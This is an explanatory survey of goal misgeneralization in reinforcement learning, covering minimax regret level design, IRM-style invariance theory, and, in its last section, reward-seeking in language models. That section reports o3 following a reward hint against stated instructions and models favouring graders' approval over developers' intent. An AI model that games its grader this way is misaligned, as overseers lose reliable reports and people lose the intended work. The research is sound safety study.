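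Minimax regret training replaces the fixed distribution with an adversary that selects the levels where the current policy has the highest regret. The aim is to minimize the policy's worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any α and β, any policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best average return in deployment.

The adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution, so the policy's regret in deployment cannot exceed its worst-case regret. A policy that can see the whole level can act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has regret of at most ε in deployment. The converse holds because a policy within ε of the best return on every distribution must have worst-case regret of at most ε. If the adversary falls short of the maximum regret by up to δ,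 the guarantee weakens to ε + δ.

For example, suppose 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 0.02, and following the cue loses 0.7 in each distinguishing level. The cue-seeker then loses 0.007 on average in training, and would lose only 0.01 even if it earned nothing in those levels, so ordinary training may accept it. If 90% of the deployment levels are distinguishing, its average loss there is 0.63. An adversary that chooses only distinguishing levels raises the cue-seeker's regret to 0.7, which is 35 times the tolerance. A much weaker adversary would also be enough to exceed the tolerance, because raising the share of distinguishing levels to 3% brings the average loss to 0.021.

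### Impossible levels and hidden information

An adversary that looked for the lowest return instead of the highest regret would favour impossible levels. If walls surround the cheese, every policy earns the minimum return of zero, so the regret is also zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried return-minimizing adversaries in a maze with cheese usually in the corner. For most training distributions, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of those produced by the ordinary generator. The agents performed badly even when the cheese was in its usual corner, probably because they seldom received any reward to learn from.

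The minimax guarantee also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about the level. Suppose that in some levels a coin is hidden behind one of two doors, and the agent can open only one. If a success is worth 1, the agent's best strategy against an adversary is to guess at random, which gives a regret of 0.5. An agent that follows the cue, and so has a regret of 0.4 in levels where the coin is visible but displaced, still has a worst-case regret of 0.5 and therefore meets the minimax objective exactly.

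*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how this stalls training. Once the agent reaches the lowest possible worst-case regret, the adversary samples only levels in which regret cannot fall further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined objective similar to that paper's could address the problem by then reducing regret in other levels.

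### How the methods choose levels

Domain randomization is ordinary training on randomly generated levels. In each round, the program samples a new batch of levels from a fixed distribution, has the agent play them and updates the agent's policy from the results. On average, a share α of the levels in each batch is distinguishing. Methods that instead adapt the levels to the agent are called *unsupervised environment design*. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes domain randomization as the special case in which every level has the same score, so levels are chosen at random.

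Prioritized level replay keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret. In the version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, the store holds 4,096 levels. In about two thirds of the rounds, the program generates new levels, has the agent play them without learning from them, and estimates the agent's regret on each. Levels with high enough estimates replace the stored levels with the lowest. In the remaining rounds, the agent trains on levels from the store, and the program updates their estimates. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) explains that a level's chance of replay depends on both its estimated regret and the age of the estimate. An old estimate may be inaccurate because the agent has since changed.

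*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) argues that training on new random levels can bias the agent towards policies that do well in those levels but are less robust. If the agent learns only from replayed levels and the process reaches a Nash equilibrium, its policy minimizes worst-case regret.

ACCEL, the method from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), also edits stored levels. After the agent trains on them, the program makes random changes, estimates the agent's regret in the edited levels and stores those with high estimates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 12 changes at a time, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the mouse's starting position. Once the store contains one distinguishing level, editing can produce many similar ones, whereas replay alone gets another only when the generator produces it. ACCEL has the same guarantee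 as replay at a Nash equilibrium, but training may never reach one in practice.

An earlier method, PAIRED, also trains the level generator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that PAIRED rewards the generator for levels that are easy for one agent and hard for another, estimating regret as the difference between the two agents' returns. This estimate can expose a false cue if one agent seeks the coin and the other runs to the end, but if both run to the end, the difference is zero however badly they do.

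All these methods need to estimate regret because the true regret depends on the return of the best policy, which is usually unknown. In their main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two estimates. The sampled estimate takes the highest return the agent has achieved in a level and subtracts its latest average return in that level. The exact estimate replaces the highest achieved return with the true maximum, which a separate program calculates. In a cheese maze, the maximum return is γⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of steps in the shortest path and γ is the discount factor.

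### How rare the useful levels can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the methods in three gridworlds, each a 13 × 13 maze. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents mostly on distinguishing levels.

| Gridworld | Cue | Distinguishing levels | Approximate share domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | The top left corner | The cheese is elsewhere | 10% |
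| Cheese on a dish | A dish that usually holds the cheese | The cheese and the dish are apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collecting keys | Ten keys and three chests, instead of three keys and ten chests | 10% |

Below these thresholds, agents trained with domain randomization remained skilful but followed the cue. They did well in levels like most of those in training, but in the distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they needed.

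Regret-based methods usually worked with much smaller shares of distinguishing levels. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all of them succeeded when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with even fewer. Level editing with exact regret did well in all three gridworlds at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. Replay with sampled regret was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods. In most cases, the adversaries selected distinguishing levels far more often than the generator produced them, as the theory predicts. But when the researchers kept one maze fixed and tried the cheese in 122 positions, some of the trained agents still failed at particular positions.

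All the methods were compared on the same amount of training experience, but the regret-based ones also required playing extra levels to estimate regret. In the two cheese gridworlds, a training run took about 80 minutes with a regret-based method and 40 with domain randomization. Training longer with domain randomization only partly closed the gap. With the cheese on a dish and 0.1% distinguishing levels, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps did not make it as robust as most regret-based methods were within 200 million.

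The learner's biases affect these thresholds. The network receives each maze as a stack of grids marking where objects are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the dish six identical grids and the cheese only one, which made the dish easier to learn about. When they gave the dish a single grid too, even domain randomization was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. Extra grids for the dish made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. So the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun isn't a general rule for how many distinguishing levels are enough.

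Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a restriction like the one in the 2022 maze sweep, placing the cheese only in a region near the corner in the distinguishing levels. Agents trained with domain randomization earned low returns when the cheese could be anywhere, regardless of the region's size. The regret-based methods increased the share of these levels, and in some cases this was enough for the agent to seek the cheese throughout the maze.

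### Keys, chests and biased estimates

In the keys and chests gridworld, level editing with sampled regret did worse than domain randomization. The agent can open at most three chests whether a level has three or ten, but ten chests give it many more chances to open one by accident. In a level with only three, it is less likely ever to achieve a high return, so the sampled estimate of the maximum return is too low and the agent's regret looks small.

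Suppose the agent has never opened more than one chest in a level with many keys, and now opens 0.8 on average. If we ignore discounting, its estimated regret is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, while its true regret is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. In a level with many chests, it once opened all three and now averages 2.5, so its estimated and true regret are both 0.5. An adversary using these estimates would choose the level with many chests, although the agent would learn more from the level with many keys.

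Level editing can then make the problem worse by filling the store with variants of the wrong levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that biased regret estimates distorted level editing even more than replay. Level editing succeeded in the same gridworld when it used exact regret. Calculating exact regret requires the best possible return in each level, which the program found by comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. This would be impractical for most larger tasks.

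Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, examine the same weakness in tests of general skill. In some of their mazes, a locked door blocks the only route, so the agent has to find a key first. Random generation rarely produces these levels, and they may be the hardest to learn. A regret estimate based on the agent's best attempt will be too low for these levels until an attempt goes well.

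Their alternative, maximised negative advantage, uses the agent's predictions of its future reward. Suppose an agent predicts a return of 0.3 at the start of a level and, after a few moves, reaches a position from which it predicts 0.8. If the predictions are correct, the level has no random events and we ignore discounting, then some policy can earn at least 0.8, so the agent's regret at the start is at least 0.5. The practical version averages such comparisons over the agent's whole path. It improved results for all the level-choosing methods in the study.

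Scoring levels by how far the agent's reward falls short of the critic's prediction might make a misgeneralizing agent easier to expose. In CoinRun, the critic predicted high rewards near the end wall whether or not a coin was visible. An agent that had learned to run to the wall instead of the coin would get less reward than predicted when it found no coin there, so the level would get a high score. But predictions can also be too high in impossible levels, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This rule would also discard a level with a displaced coin if the agent had never reached the coin.

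The same difficulty affects *learnability*, the score that *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses to choose levels. One common formula for learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent solves the level. The maximum is 0.25, when p is one half. A level where the end-runner hits the displaced coin 30% of the time scores 0.21, but a level where it never hits the coin scores zero, the same as one it has mastered. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues published their results, nobody had tested learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

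Scale is another difficulty. Mead and colleagues found that replay methods fail in larger environments, where random generation seldom produces useful levels. They instead trained a generator that builds each part of a level only when the agent first sees it. The generator gets feedback throughout the attempt instead of a single score at the end, so it can more easily learn which choices made the level difficult. Their method matched or exceeded replay in small environments and did much better in large ones. Whether it also helps agents choose the goal over a cue remains untested.

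### When the generator never separates the goal from the cue

In the original CoinRun experiment, α was zero. Replay cannot help there, because it can only choose among levels the generator produces, and all of them place the coin at the end. The minimax theorem still holds, because its adversary can choose any possible level, including those the generator never produces.

Level editing can reach distinguishing levels only if its edits can create them. In the main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose edits that never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, so level editing also failed when α was zero. They then tried a version in which the last of the 12 edits moved the cheese to a random place or, in the keys and chests gridworld, randomly chose whether keys or chests would be scarce. This version filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented misgeneralization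 even when the generator produced none, with both exact and sampled estimates of regret.

Another version moved the cheese away from the cue with probability α and otherwise put it back at the cue. When α was zero, its edits could not create distinguishing levels either. When α was small but positive, it did worse than the version that never changed a level's type, probably because most edits to a distinguishing level put the cheese back at the cue, so the level no longer distinguished the goal from the cue.

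A designer doesn't need to know in advance which cue the agent will follow, but the level edits must be able to separate that cue from the goal. In CoinRun, a program that moves objects at random can do this, but one that changes only the scenery and enemies cannot. If no available level separates the cue from the goal, a policy that seeks the cue has zero regret in every level, so minimax regret scores it and the goal-seeking policy equally, as an invariance penalty does.

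### Can the designer build the levels?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the agent can train in levels that distinguish the goal from the cue once the method finds them. This is easy in a game whose program can put a coin anywhere. For other tasks, they suggest simulators and learned models that generate environments. If the designer cannot create any distinguishing level before deployment, the agent may have to ask an expert when it meets an unfamiliar situation.

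Simulated levels also have to keep the goal distinguishable from cues, including any the simulator adds. If a simulator can move the coin but always draws a bright patch of light around it, the agent may learn to seek the patch. Every simulated level would be non-distinguishing for this new cue, so the agent's regret would not show that it was seeking the patch.

### Is the reward right in unusual levels?

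The theorems also assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. A designer who has tested the reward only in levels with a coin at the end may not have checked that assumption. If the program mistakenly rewards touching the end wall, moving the coin will teach the agent to ignore the coin. A regret-maximizing adversary could make such an error more harmful. If a rare bug gives a large reward for a useless action, a policy that doesn't take that action has high measured regret, so the adversary will keep choosing levels with the bug. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in unusual cases and leave the problem to future work.

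Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, address errors in the reward itself. They start with a known reference policy and assume that, in the situations it visits, the designer's written reward has a correlation of r with the true one. The agent then trains to do as well as possible under the worst reward function that fits this assumption. If the assumption is correct and the new policy takes only actions the reference policy sometimes takes in the same situations, its improvement in true reward over the reference policy is at least

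r · E − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E²).

Here E is the new policy's average written reward, scaled so that the reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. χ² measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the reference policy's. With r = 0.8, E = 1 and χ² = 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 standard deviations of the true reward. If χ² rises to 5, the bound falls to −0.4, so the new policy could be worse than the reference policy.

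In five test environments, policies trained this way had better worst-case rewards than those trained with an earlier method that penalized departures from the reference policy. But the approach cannot identify the goal in a completely new level. If the reference policy never visits a situation, the correlation gives no information about the reward there, and the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues therefore give a reason to stay close to familiar behaviour, but minimax regret needs a reward that can be trusted in unfamiliar levels.

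### How bad is a high regret?

Regret compares an agent with the best possible policy, so it doesn't show whether the agent did any harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that theoretical work should also compare an agent with the baseline value, which is the value of what would have happened without the agent. Performance below the baseline is detrimental but not necessarily catastrophic, since a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below it. To measure how severe the harm is, the paper adds a much lower reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences.

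An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level and misses the coin has high regret, but it does no worse than if nobody had played, since the return is zero either way. The agent that followed a misleading partner around the coloured spheres earned less than it usually would have by standing still. A bound on regret can rule out this kind of harm, where an agent does worse than no agent, if the best policy beats the no-agent baseline by more than the bound. For example, if regret is at most 0.02, an agent is sure to do better than no agent when the best policy's advantage over the baseline is 0.05, but not when it is 0.01.

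## How many environments are needed and how they must differ

CoinRun's generator varied the layout, obstacles and enemies but always placed the coin at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues list such variety among the conditions for goal misgeneralization. Without it, an agent tends to memorise action sequences that fail as soon as the level changes, so it has no robust skills for pursuing the wrong goal.

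Whether training can separate a goal from a cue depends on how many independent ways the cue's link to the reward changes. The number of levels or environments is a poor guide to this. Researchers have worked out this dependence most fully for linear prediction.

### General position

Arjovsky and colleagues gave a condition under which invariance in the training environments guarantees invariance in all the others. In their setting, the outcome is a linear function of some stable features plus noise ε. The learner observes a vector X of d numbers that mix the stable features with others whose relation to the noise can change between environments.

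Let r be the number of independent features that the learned representation keeps. The training environments are in *linear general position* of degree r if there are more than d − r + d/r of them and, for every nonzero vector x, the vectors

Σₑx − E[Xᵉεᵉ]

span more than d − r dimensions. There is one such vector for each environment e, and Σₑ is the matrix of average products of the observed features there.

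Suppose a representation passes the invariance test in every training environment, and let x be the difference between its coefficients and the correct ones. All the vectors above must then lie in the space of directions that the representation discards, which has only d − r dimensions. If the vectors span more than d − r dimensions, as the condition requires, x must be zero, so the coefficients are correct.

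With 100 observed numbers, the condition requires more than 199 environments if the representation keeps one feature, more than 100 if it keeps ten and more than 52 if it keeps fifty. Arjovsky and colleagues call their result pessimistic, and their coloured-digits experiment succeeded with two environments. They could not prove a similar result for non-linear representations.

They also prove that environments with randomly chosen statistics almost never violate the spanning requirement. This result doesn't help with CoinRun, because its designer deliberately programmed it to put every coin beside the wall. Splitting one dataset into random halves doesn't help either, because both halves have the same distribution. Splitting the data by some other variable can create real differences, but it can also introduce false correlations or destroy the stable relation.

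### A cue that two environments hide

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharper threshold for classification. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1, and each observation combines stable features with cue features. The cue features in environment e have mean y·μₑ, so the vector μₑ describes how strongly each cue feature is associated with the label in that environment. All the noise is Gaussian.

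Let E be the number of environments and dₑ the number of cue features. If the observations mix the features linearly and E is greater than dₑ, no useful predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint uses the cue features, except in degenerate cases. If E is at most dₑ and the vectors μₑ are linearly independent, some predictor satisfies the constraint while using cue features. This predictor has a lower training loss than the best stable predictor, so IRM selects it.

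Two cue features are enough to show how this happens. Suppose their noise has variance 1, and

μ₁ = (2, 1) and μ₂ = (1, 2).

The strengths of the two features change between the environments but add up to 3 in each. If the learner adds the features and divides by √2, the result has an average of about 2.12 times the label and a variance of 1 in both environments. The same classifier is therefore best in both and satisfies the constraint.

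Suppose there is one stable feature with mean y and variance 1, and the two labels are equally common. A predictor using the stable feature is right 84% of the time, while one using only the sum of the cue features is right 98% of the time. If a later environment reverses the cues' link to the label, the cue-only predictor is right only 2% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such cue-only predictors can beat the stable one whenever the combined cue is strong enough.

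E vectors have at most E − 1 independent differences, because every difference can be computed from the E − 1 found by subtracting μ₁ from each of the other vectors. The two environments here have only one, μ₂ − μ₁ = (−1, 1). The direction (1, 1) is perpendicular to it, so comparing the environments gives no information about the sum.

A third environment with μ₃ = (2, 2) would show that the sum is not invariant, because the sum rises to 4. One with μ₃ = (0, 3) would not, even though it differs more from the first environment, because the sum is still 3. If a cue has the same strength in every environment, as the end of the level does, the difference between any two environments' μ is zero in that cue's position, however many environments there are.

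With 5 stable features and 50 cue features, the general-position result requires more than 61 environments, while Rosenfeld and colleagues' result requires 51. They also show that 50 are too few for IRM in their model. Images may contain thousands of cue features, but few datasets come from thousands of distinct sources.

### Differences that the test fails to detect

A cue can vary between environments and still pass an invariance test. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes an outcome Y, with variance 1, that has a cause X₁ and an effect X₂. X₂ equals sY plus noise of variance 1, where s is ½ in one environment and 2 in the other.

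The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₂ alone is s/(s² + 1), which is 0.4 in both environments. The effect therefore passes the same test as the cause, although its link to the outcome quadruples between environments. The average squared error for the cause is 0.5 in both environments. For the effect, it is 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second, so the totals are equal. The effect would fail the test if a third environment had s = 1, because the best coefficient there is 0.5. The variance penalty would already detect the effect from its unequal errors in the first two.

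Kamath and colleagues trace the failure in their second example, where shape is right 90% of the time and colour 80% or 75%, to the gap between IRM's full constraint and the penalty used in practice. A predictor can output a when shape and colour both indicate the label +1, and b when shape indicates +1 and colour −1, with the signs reversed in the opposite cases. If colour is right with probability q, the gradient penalty is zero when

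a²(0.1 + 0.8q) + b²(0.9 − 0.8q) = a(q − 0.1) + b(0.9 − q).

Each side of the equation is a straight line in q. If the two lines meet at both q = 0.8 and q = 0.75, they are the same line, so a predictor that passes in these two environments passes for every value of q. Adding more environments of this type, even infinitely many, therefore rules out no further predictors.

One solution is a ≈ 0.96 and b ≈ 0.29, which uses both shape and colour. Its training losses are about 0.15 and 0.17, compared with 0.18 for the shape predictor, so the learner chooses it. This solution violates the full constraint because, when both features indicate +1, the average label is about 0.95 in one environment and 0.93 in the other, so the best output differs. The practical penalty doesn't detect this difference because it only measures whether multiplying all the outputs by one number would reduce the loss. Kamath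 and colleagues also found that IRM is fragile when it has to estimate invariance from a limited sample.

### Non-linear predictors

A non-linear predictor can behave well near the training environments and badly elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one that uses only the stable features when the cue features are close to values typical of some training environment. Everywhere else, it also uses the cue features, as a model trained on the pooled data would.

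With many cue features, almost no training examples fall outside the typical regions. For 1,000 cue features, one choice of region size leaves out at most about one example in 37 trillion, so the invariance penalty is close to zero. But in a new environment far from all the training environments, nearly every example falls outside them. If the cues' correlation with the label also reverses strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than about 97% of the time.

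This is an existence proof, and a real network may never learn such a contrived rule. But it does show that, outside the linear case, it is unsafe to assume each environment removes one wrong solution. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the training environments would have to roughly cover the possible ones, in which case training on the pooled data should also do well.

### Richer differences need fewer environments

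Fewer environments are needed if each one reveals more. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) extends the model above by letting the covariances of the cue features (how they vary together) differ randomly between environments. Its method finds the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances match across a small group of environments. It keeps only those combinations, then repeats the search among them with a new group.

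A combination of cue features may match by chance in one group but is unlikely to match in the next. Each round removes a constant fraction of the cue dimensions, so the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of cue features. On the same data, Chen and colleagues show that IRM can fail even with as many environments as cue features, because it doesn't use most of the information in the covariances.

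The reduction in the number of environments depends on the assumption that every combination of cue features varies randomly across environments. If one combination had the same distribution in every environment, the method would keep it along with the stable features.

### Sampling environments from a family

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) assumes almost nothing about how the environments in a family are related, only that some available predictor has an acceptable error in all of them. It examines how many of these environments a learner must sample at random to do acceptably well in nearly all of the family.

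The number of environments needed is roughly proportional to the *domain shattering dimension*. This is the size of the largest set of environments such that, for every way of splitting the set in two, some available predictor has an error clearly below the acceptable limit in one part and above it in the other. The dimension can be small even when the predictors are complex, for instance if the environments are all alike.

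The guarantee covers only new environments from the same source. If every generator in a family puts the coin at the end, an agent that runs to the end does well throughout the family and satisfies the guarantee without seeking coins. Even if one generator in a thousand puts the coin elsewhere, the same agent can satisfy a guarantee that allows failure in one environment in a hundred. Sampling more environments from the family helps only if enough of them separate the coin from the end.

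### The separation parameter

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how much the environments differ with a separation parameter, γ. (It is unrelated to the discount factor.) Let mₑⱼ(x) be the average value of cue feature j in environment e among cases whose stable features equal x. Then

γ = √E[ maxⱼ (maxₑ mₑⱼ(x) − minₑ mₑⱼ(x))² ],

where the expectation runs over the values of x. For each x, the formula finds the cue feature whose average differs most between environments.

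Their main results use a linear model in which each cue feature equals the outcome times some strength, plus Gaussian noise. Only these strengths, again collected in a vector μₑ, differ between environments. In this model, γ is the largest difference in any one feature's strength between two environments. If the strengths never differ, γ is zero and all the environments have the same distribution. Every choice of features then passes the invariance test, so no amount of data can identify the stable ones.

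A positive γ is necessary in this model but not sufficient, because γ considers cue features one at a time. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a directional condition based on the matrix

F = Σ (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of environments. The smallest eigenvalue of F measures how much the least-varied combination of cue features changes. If it is above zero, every combination changes somewhere, and the invariance test identifies the stable features except in rare cases where effects cancel. With c cue features, this requires at least c + 1 environments, which agrees with the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

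The earlier vectors show the difference between the two measures.

| Cue strengths in the environments | γ | Smallest eigenvalue of F | Does the sum of the cues vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 1 | 0 | No |
| (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3) | 2 | 0 | No |
| (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2) | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Adding (0, 3) doubles γ and leaves the hidden cue hidden. Adding (2, 2) leaves γ unchanged and exposes it.

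### How much data a small difference requires

When every direction varies enough relative to γ, and under some further regularity conditions, Zhou and colleagues find a critical number of examples per environment,

n* = C · k(d − k) / (Eγ²).

In this formula, d is the number of observed features, k is the number of stable ones, E is the number of environments, and C depends on noise and other details. No method can reliably find the stable features with fewer than n*/2 examples, but some method can with more than 2n*, and its error shrinks as the data grow. The square appears because random error in an average falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many.

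Suppose a problem has one stable feature, four cue features and five environments, and C is 200. If γ is 0.4, the formula gives 1,000 examples per environment, or 5,000 in total. If the designer makes the environments more alike, so that γ falls to 0.1, the requirement grows by a factor of (0.4/0.1)² = 16, to 16,000 examples per environment, or 80,000 in total.

Adding environments with equally small differences doesn't reduce the total number of examples needed. With 80 environments, each needs only 1,000 examples, but the total is still 80,000. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, also finds that the number of examples needed per environment is inversely proportional to the number of environments.

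In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features identified from 20% to 100%. The standard simulation had 16 cue features but only four environments, fewer than the 17 that the directional condition requires. The methods could still succeed because each feature was a separate column of data, so they didn't have to rule out every mixture of features.

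The results on images are harder to interpret. With coloured digits, raising γ from 0 to 0.8 improved IRM's worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84% and pooled training's from 54% to 76%. IRM was already ahead when γ was zero, so something other than a comparison between environments must have helped it. With bird photographs, the "high diversity" setting removed the link between bird and background. Pooled training gained 16 percentage points on the worst group and IRM gained 12. This result supports breaking a correlation more than it supports varying the correlation's strength between environments.

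### Enough data but too much computation

Even if the data identify the stable features, finding them may take too long. Gu and colleagues study the problem of deciding, from the exact covariances in two environments, whether any set of features has the same nonzero best coefficients in both. They prove that it is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of features. A version of the result holds even when the environments differ enough to identify the stable features.

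Zhou and colleagues reach a related conclusion for learners with limited data. They start from a prediction problem in which only a hidden combination of a few features matters, and assume that no fast algorithm can find it. They then add a cue whose strength differs between two environments. An exhaustive search can find the combination from a moderate amount of data by scoring every candidate on how well it predicts and how much it changes between the environments. Under their assumption, no fast algorithm can find it, because one that did would also solve the original problem.

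This result depends on an assumption, and Zhou and colleagues state that the assumption doesn't follow from known results about similar problems. The cue in their construction is easy to detect because its covariance with the outcome clearly differs between the environments. The hard part is finding the right feature among many candidates. There are 4,845 ways to choose 4 features from 20, but about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 from 100. In the simulations, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method.

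Both results concern specially constructed hard cases. Zhou and colleagues list several conditions that make the problem easier, such as when the cue features' correlations with the outcome visibly change but the stable features' correlations do not. In CoinRun, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning largely learned to seek the coin once 2% of the levels had displaced coins, so computation was evidently not the main obstacle there.

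### Agents that gather their own data

These numbers don't transfer directly to agents. A policy that turns pixels into actions is not linear, and a coin that is either present or absent is not Gaussian. The theory also assumes that each environment supplies independent examples from a fixed distribution, whereas an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

The last difference can make the problem worse, because an agent's habits can keep it from seeing variation that the levels contain, as in the maze with coloured signals.

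An agent can also do better than the theory for fixed datasets suggests, because it can explore. For example, a mouse that reaches an empty corner can go on to look for the cheese, while a classifier is limited to the photographs in its dataset.

The formula for n* also assumes that the outcome is noisy. In CoinRun, touching the coin always brings the reward, so a single visit to the end without a reward contradicts the rule that reaching the end brings it. If 40% of the coins are displaced, the first level with a displaced coin appears after 2.5 levels on average. If 10% are displaced, it appears after 10, which is four times as long, whereas the 1/γ² law would make it sixteen times as long. Changing the agent's behaviour takes many more levels than this, but there is no reason to expect their number to follow the 1/γ² law.

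### Choosing which factors to vary

A designer can start by listing the features that accompany the reward equally reliably in every environment. In CoinRun, these would include the coin, the wall behind it and the right-hand end of the level. If the list has more than one feature, the next environment should separate them. Varying the scenery is a lower priority unless the scenery is on the list.

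Zhou and colleagues suggest a check that a designer can run on the features of a preliminary model. The designer measures each feature's correlation with the outcome in every environment and subtracts the lowest value from the highest. The median of these differences is their estimate of diversity, and a low median is a reason to collect more varied environments instead of more examples. But the median can hide the most important case, a cue whose correlation with the outcome never changes. If five features have differences of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0, the median is 0.4, even though the last feature may be such a cue. The designer should also look at the individual differences and, where possible, at combinations of features.

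The factors must also vary independently. If a designer moves the coin only in levels with a blue background, the agent can learn to search for the coin when the background is blue and run to the end otherwise. A program that sets the coin's position, the background and the enemies separately avoids this. One such program can break many correlations at once, so the designer doesn't need a separate environment for each cue.

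The size of the change also matters, as it did in the cheese maze. An agent that runs to the end still passes through a coin one step from the wall, but it has to choose between the coin and the end if the coin is on a high platform or a side path.

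## The reward signal as a cue present in every training environment

In CoinRun, a designer can separate the coin from the end wall by moving one of them. The reward is harder to separate from the goal. Companies train language models with reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, and each kind has a *grader*, which scores the model's output. The grader may be a set of unit tests for a program, an answer key for a calculation, or another language model for an essay. Each source of tasks, together with its grader, is an environment.

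A cue such as "make the unit tests pass" works only in programming, so a model that also trains on essays needs a different cue for them. But working out what the current grader rewards, and then doing it, succeeds in every task, so it can remain an invariant cue however varied the tasks become.

### Why new tasks do not expose it

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 programming tasks worth one point each, and the grader rewards exactly what the developers intended. A skilled model that pursues the developers' intention earns 1,000 points, and so does an equally skilled model that pursues the grader's approval. They behave identically in training, so by the general proof no invariance penalty can separate them. Adding another 1,000 tasks with accurate graders would not help, because both models would earn 1,000 more points.

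Now suppose the tests in 20 of the tasks are faulty, so that they reject the intended solution and accept a trick. The model that pursues the intended goal earns 980 points, while the one that seeks the grader's approval still earns 1,000. In these tasks the reward follows the cue instead of the goal, unlike in a CoinRun level with a displaced coin, where it follows the goal. Ordinary training would favour the approval-seeking model, and an invariance penalty would not help, because the grader's approval predicts the reward perfectly in every environment. An adversary that selects tasks for high regret would keep choosing the faulty ones, as it would with other errors in the reward.

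Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The usual way to stop a model from relying on a false cue is to add training situations where the cue diverges from the goal, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns a high reward in those situations too.

### Wanting reward and being shaped by it

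Reward shaped the CoinRun agent's behaviour, but that doesn't show that reward was its goal. The agent had no information about the training process, and it learned to run right because running right had been rewarded. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 forum post, describes an extreme case in which a model memorises a good action for every training environment. Such a model would get high reward without representing reward.

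Højmark and colleagues use the term *reward-seeking* for a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Saying that the model "wants" reward is shorthand for the fact that its behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. Reward-seeking is a matter of degree and may depend on context. For example, a model could reason about graders in programming tasks but rely on simpler habits in ordinary conversation.

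*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a small test of this tendency in OpenAI's o3 model. The prompt included an instruction about which number to output and a hint that the model would be rewarded for going against it and outputting an odd number. A version from late in o3's reinforcement learning followed the hint more often than an early version or the released model did. It didn't do so when the hint called the number a cost or a loss, so it wasn't just following any conspicuous hint. It still sometimes followed the reward hint when the prompt said that the developers didn't want this and that a person would review its reasoning.

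### A toy model of competing motives

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when such reasoning should spread. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. The average reward is

R = p·s + (1 − p)·l.

Here p is the probability that an attempt involves reward-seeking, s is the average reward of those attempts, and l is the average reward of the others. The post calls s the reward-seeking skill. It calls l the local skill because the other attempts rely on habits that may work in only one environment. The difference s − l is the skill gap.

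All three quantities change during training. Each skill improves faster when the model uses it more, and both can eventually reach the maximum reward. If training follows the slope of R, the log-odds of reward-seeking, log(p/(1 − p)), change at the rate

α · p(1 − p) · (s − l),

where α sets the speed of learning. Reward-seeking therefore spreads while it earns more than the alternative, but very slowly if it is rare. With the same skill gap, its log-odds rise about 90 times as fast when it appears in 10% of attempts as when it appears in 0.1%.

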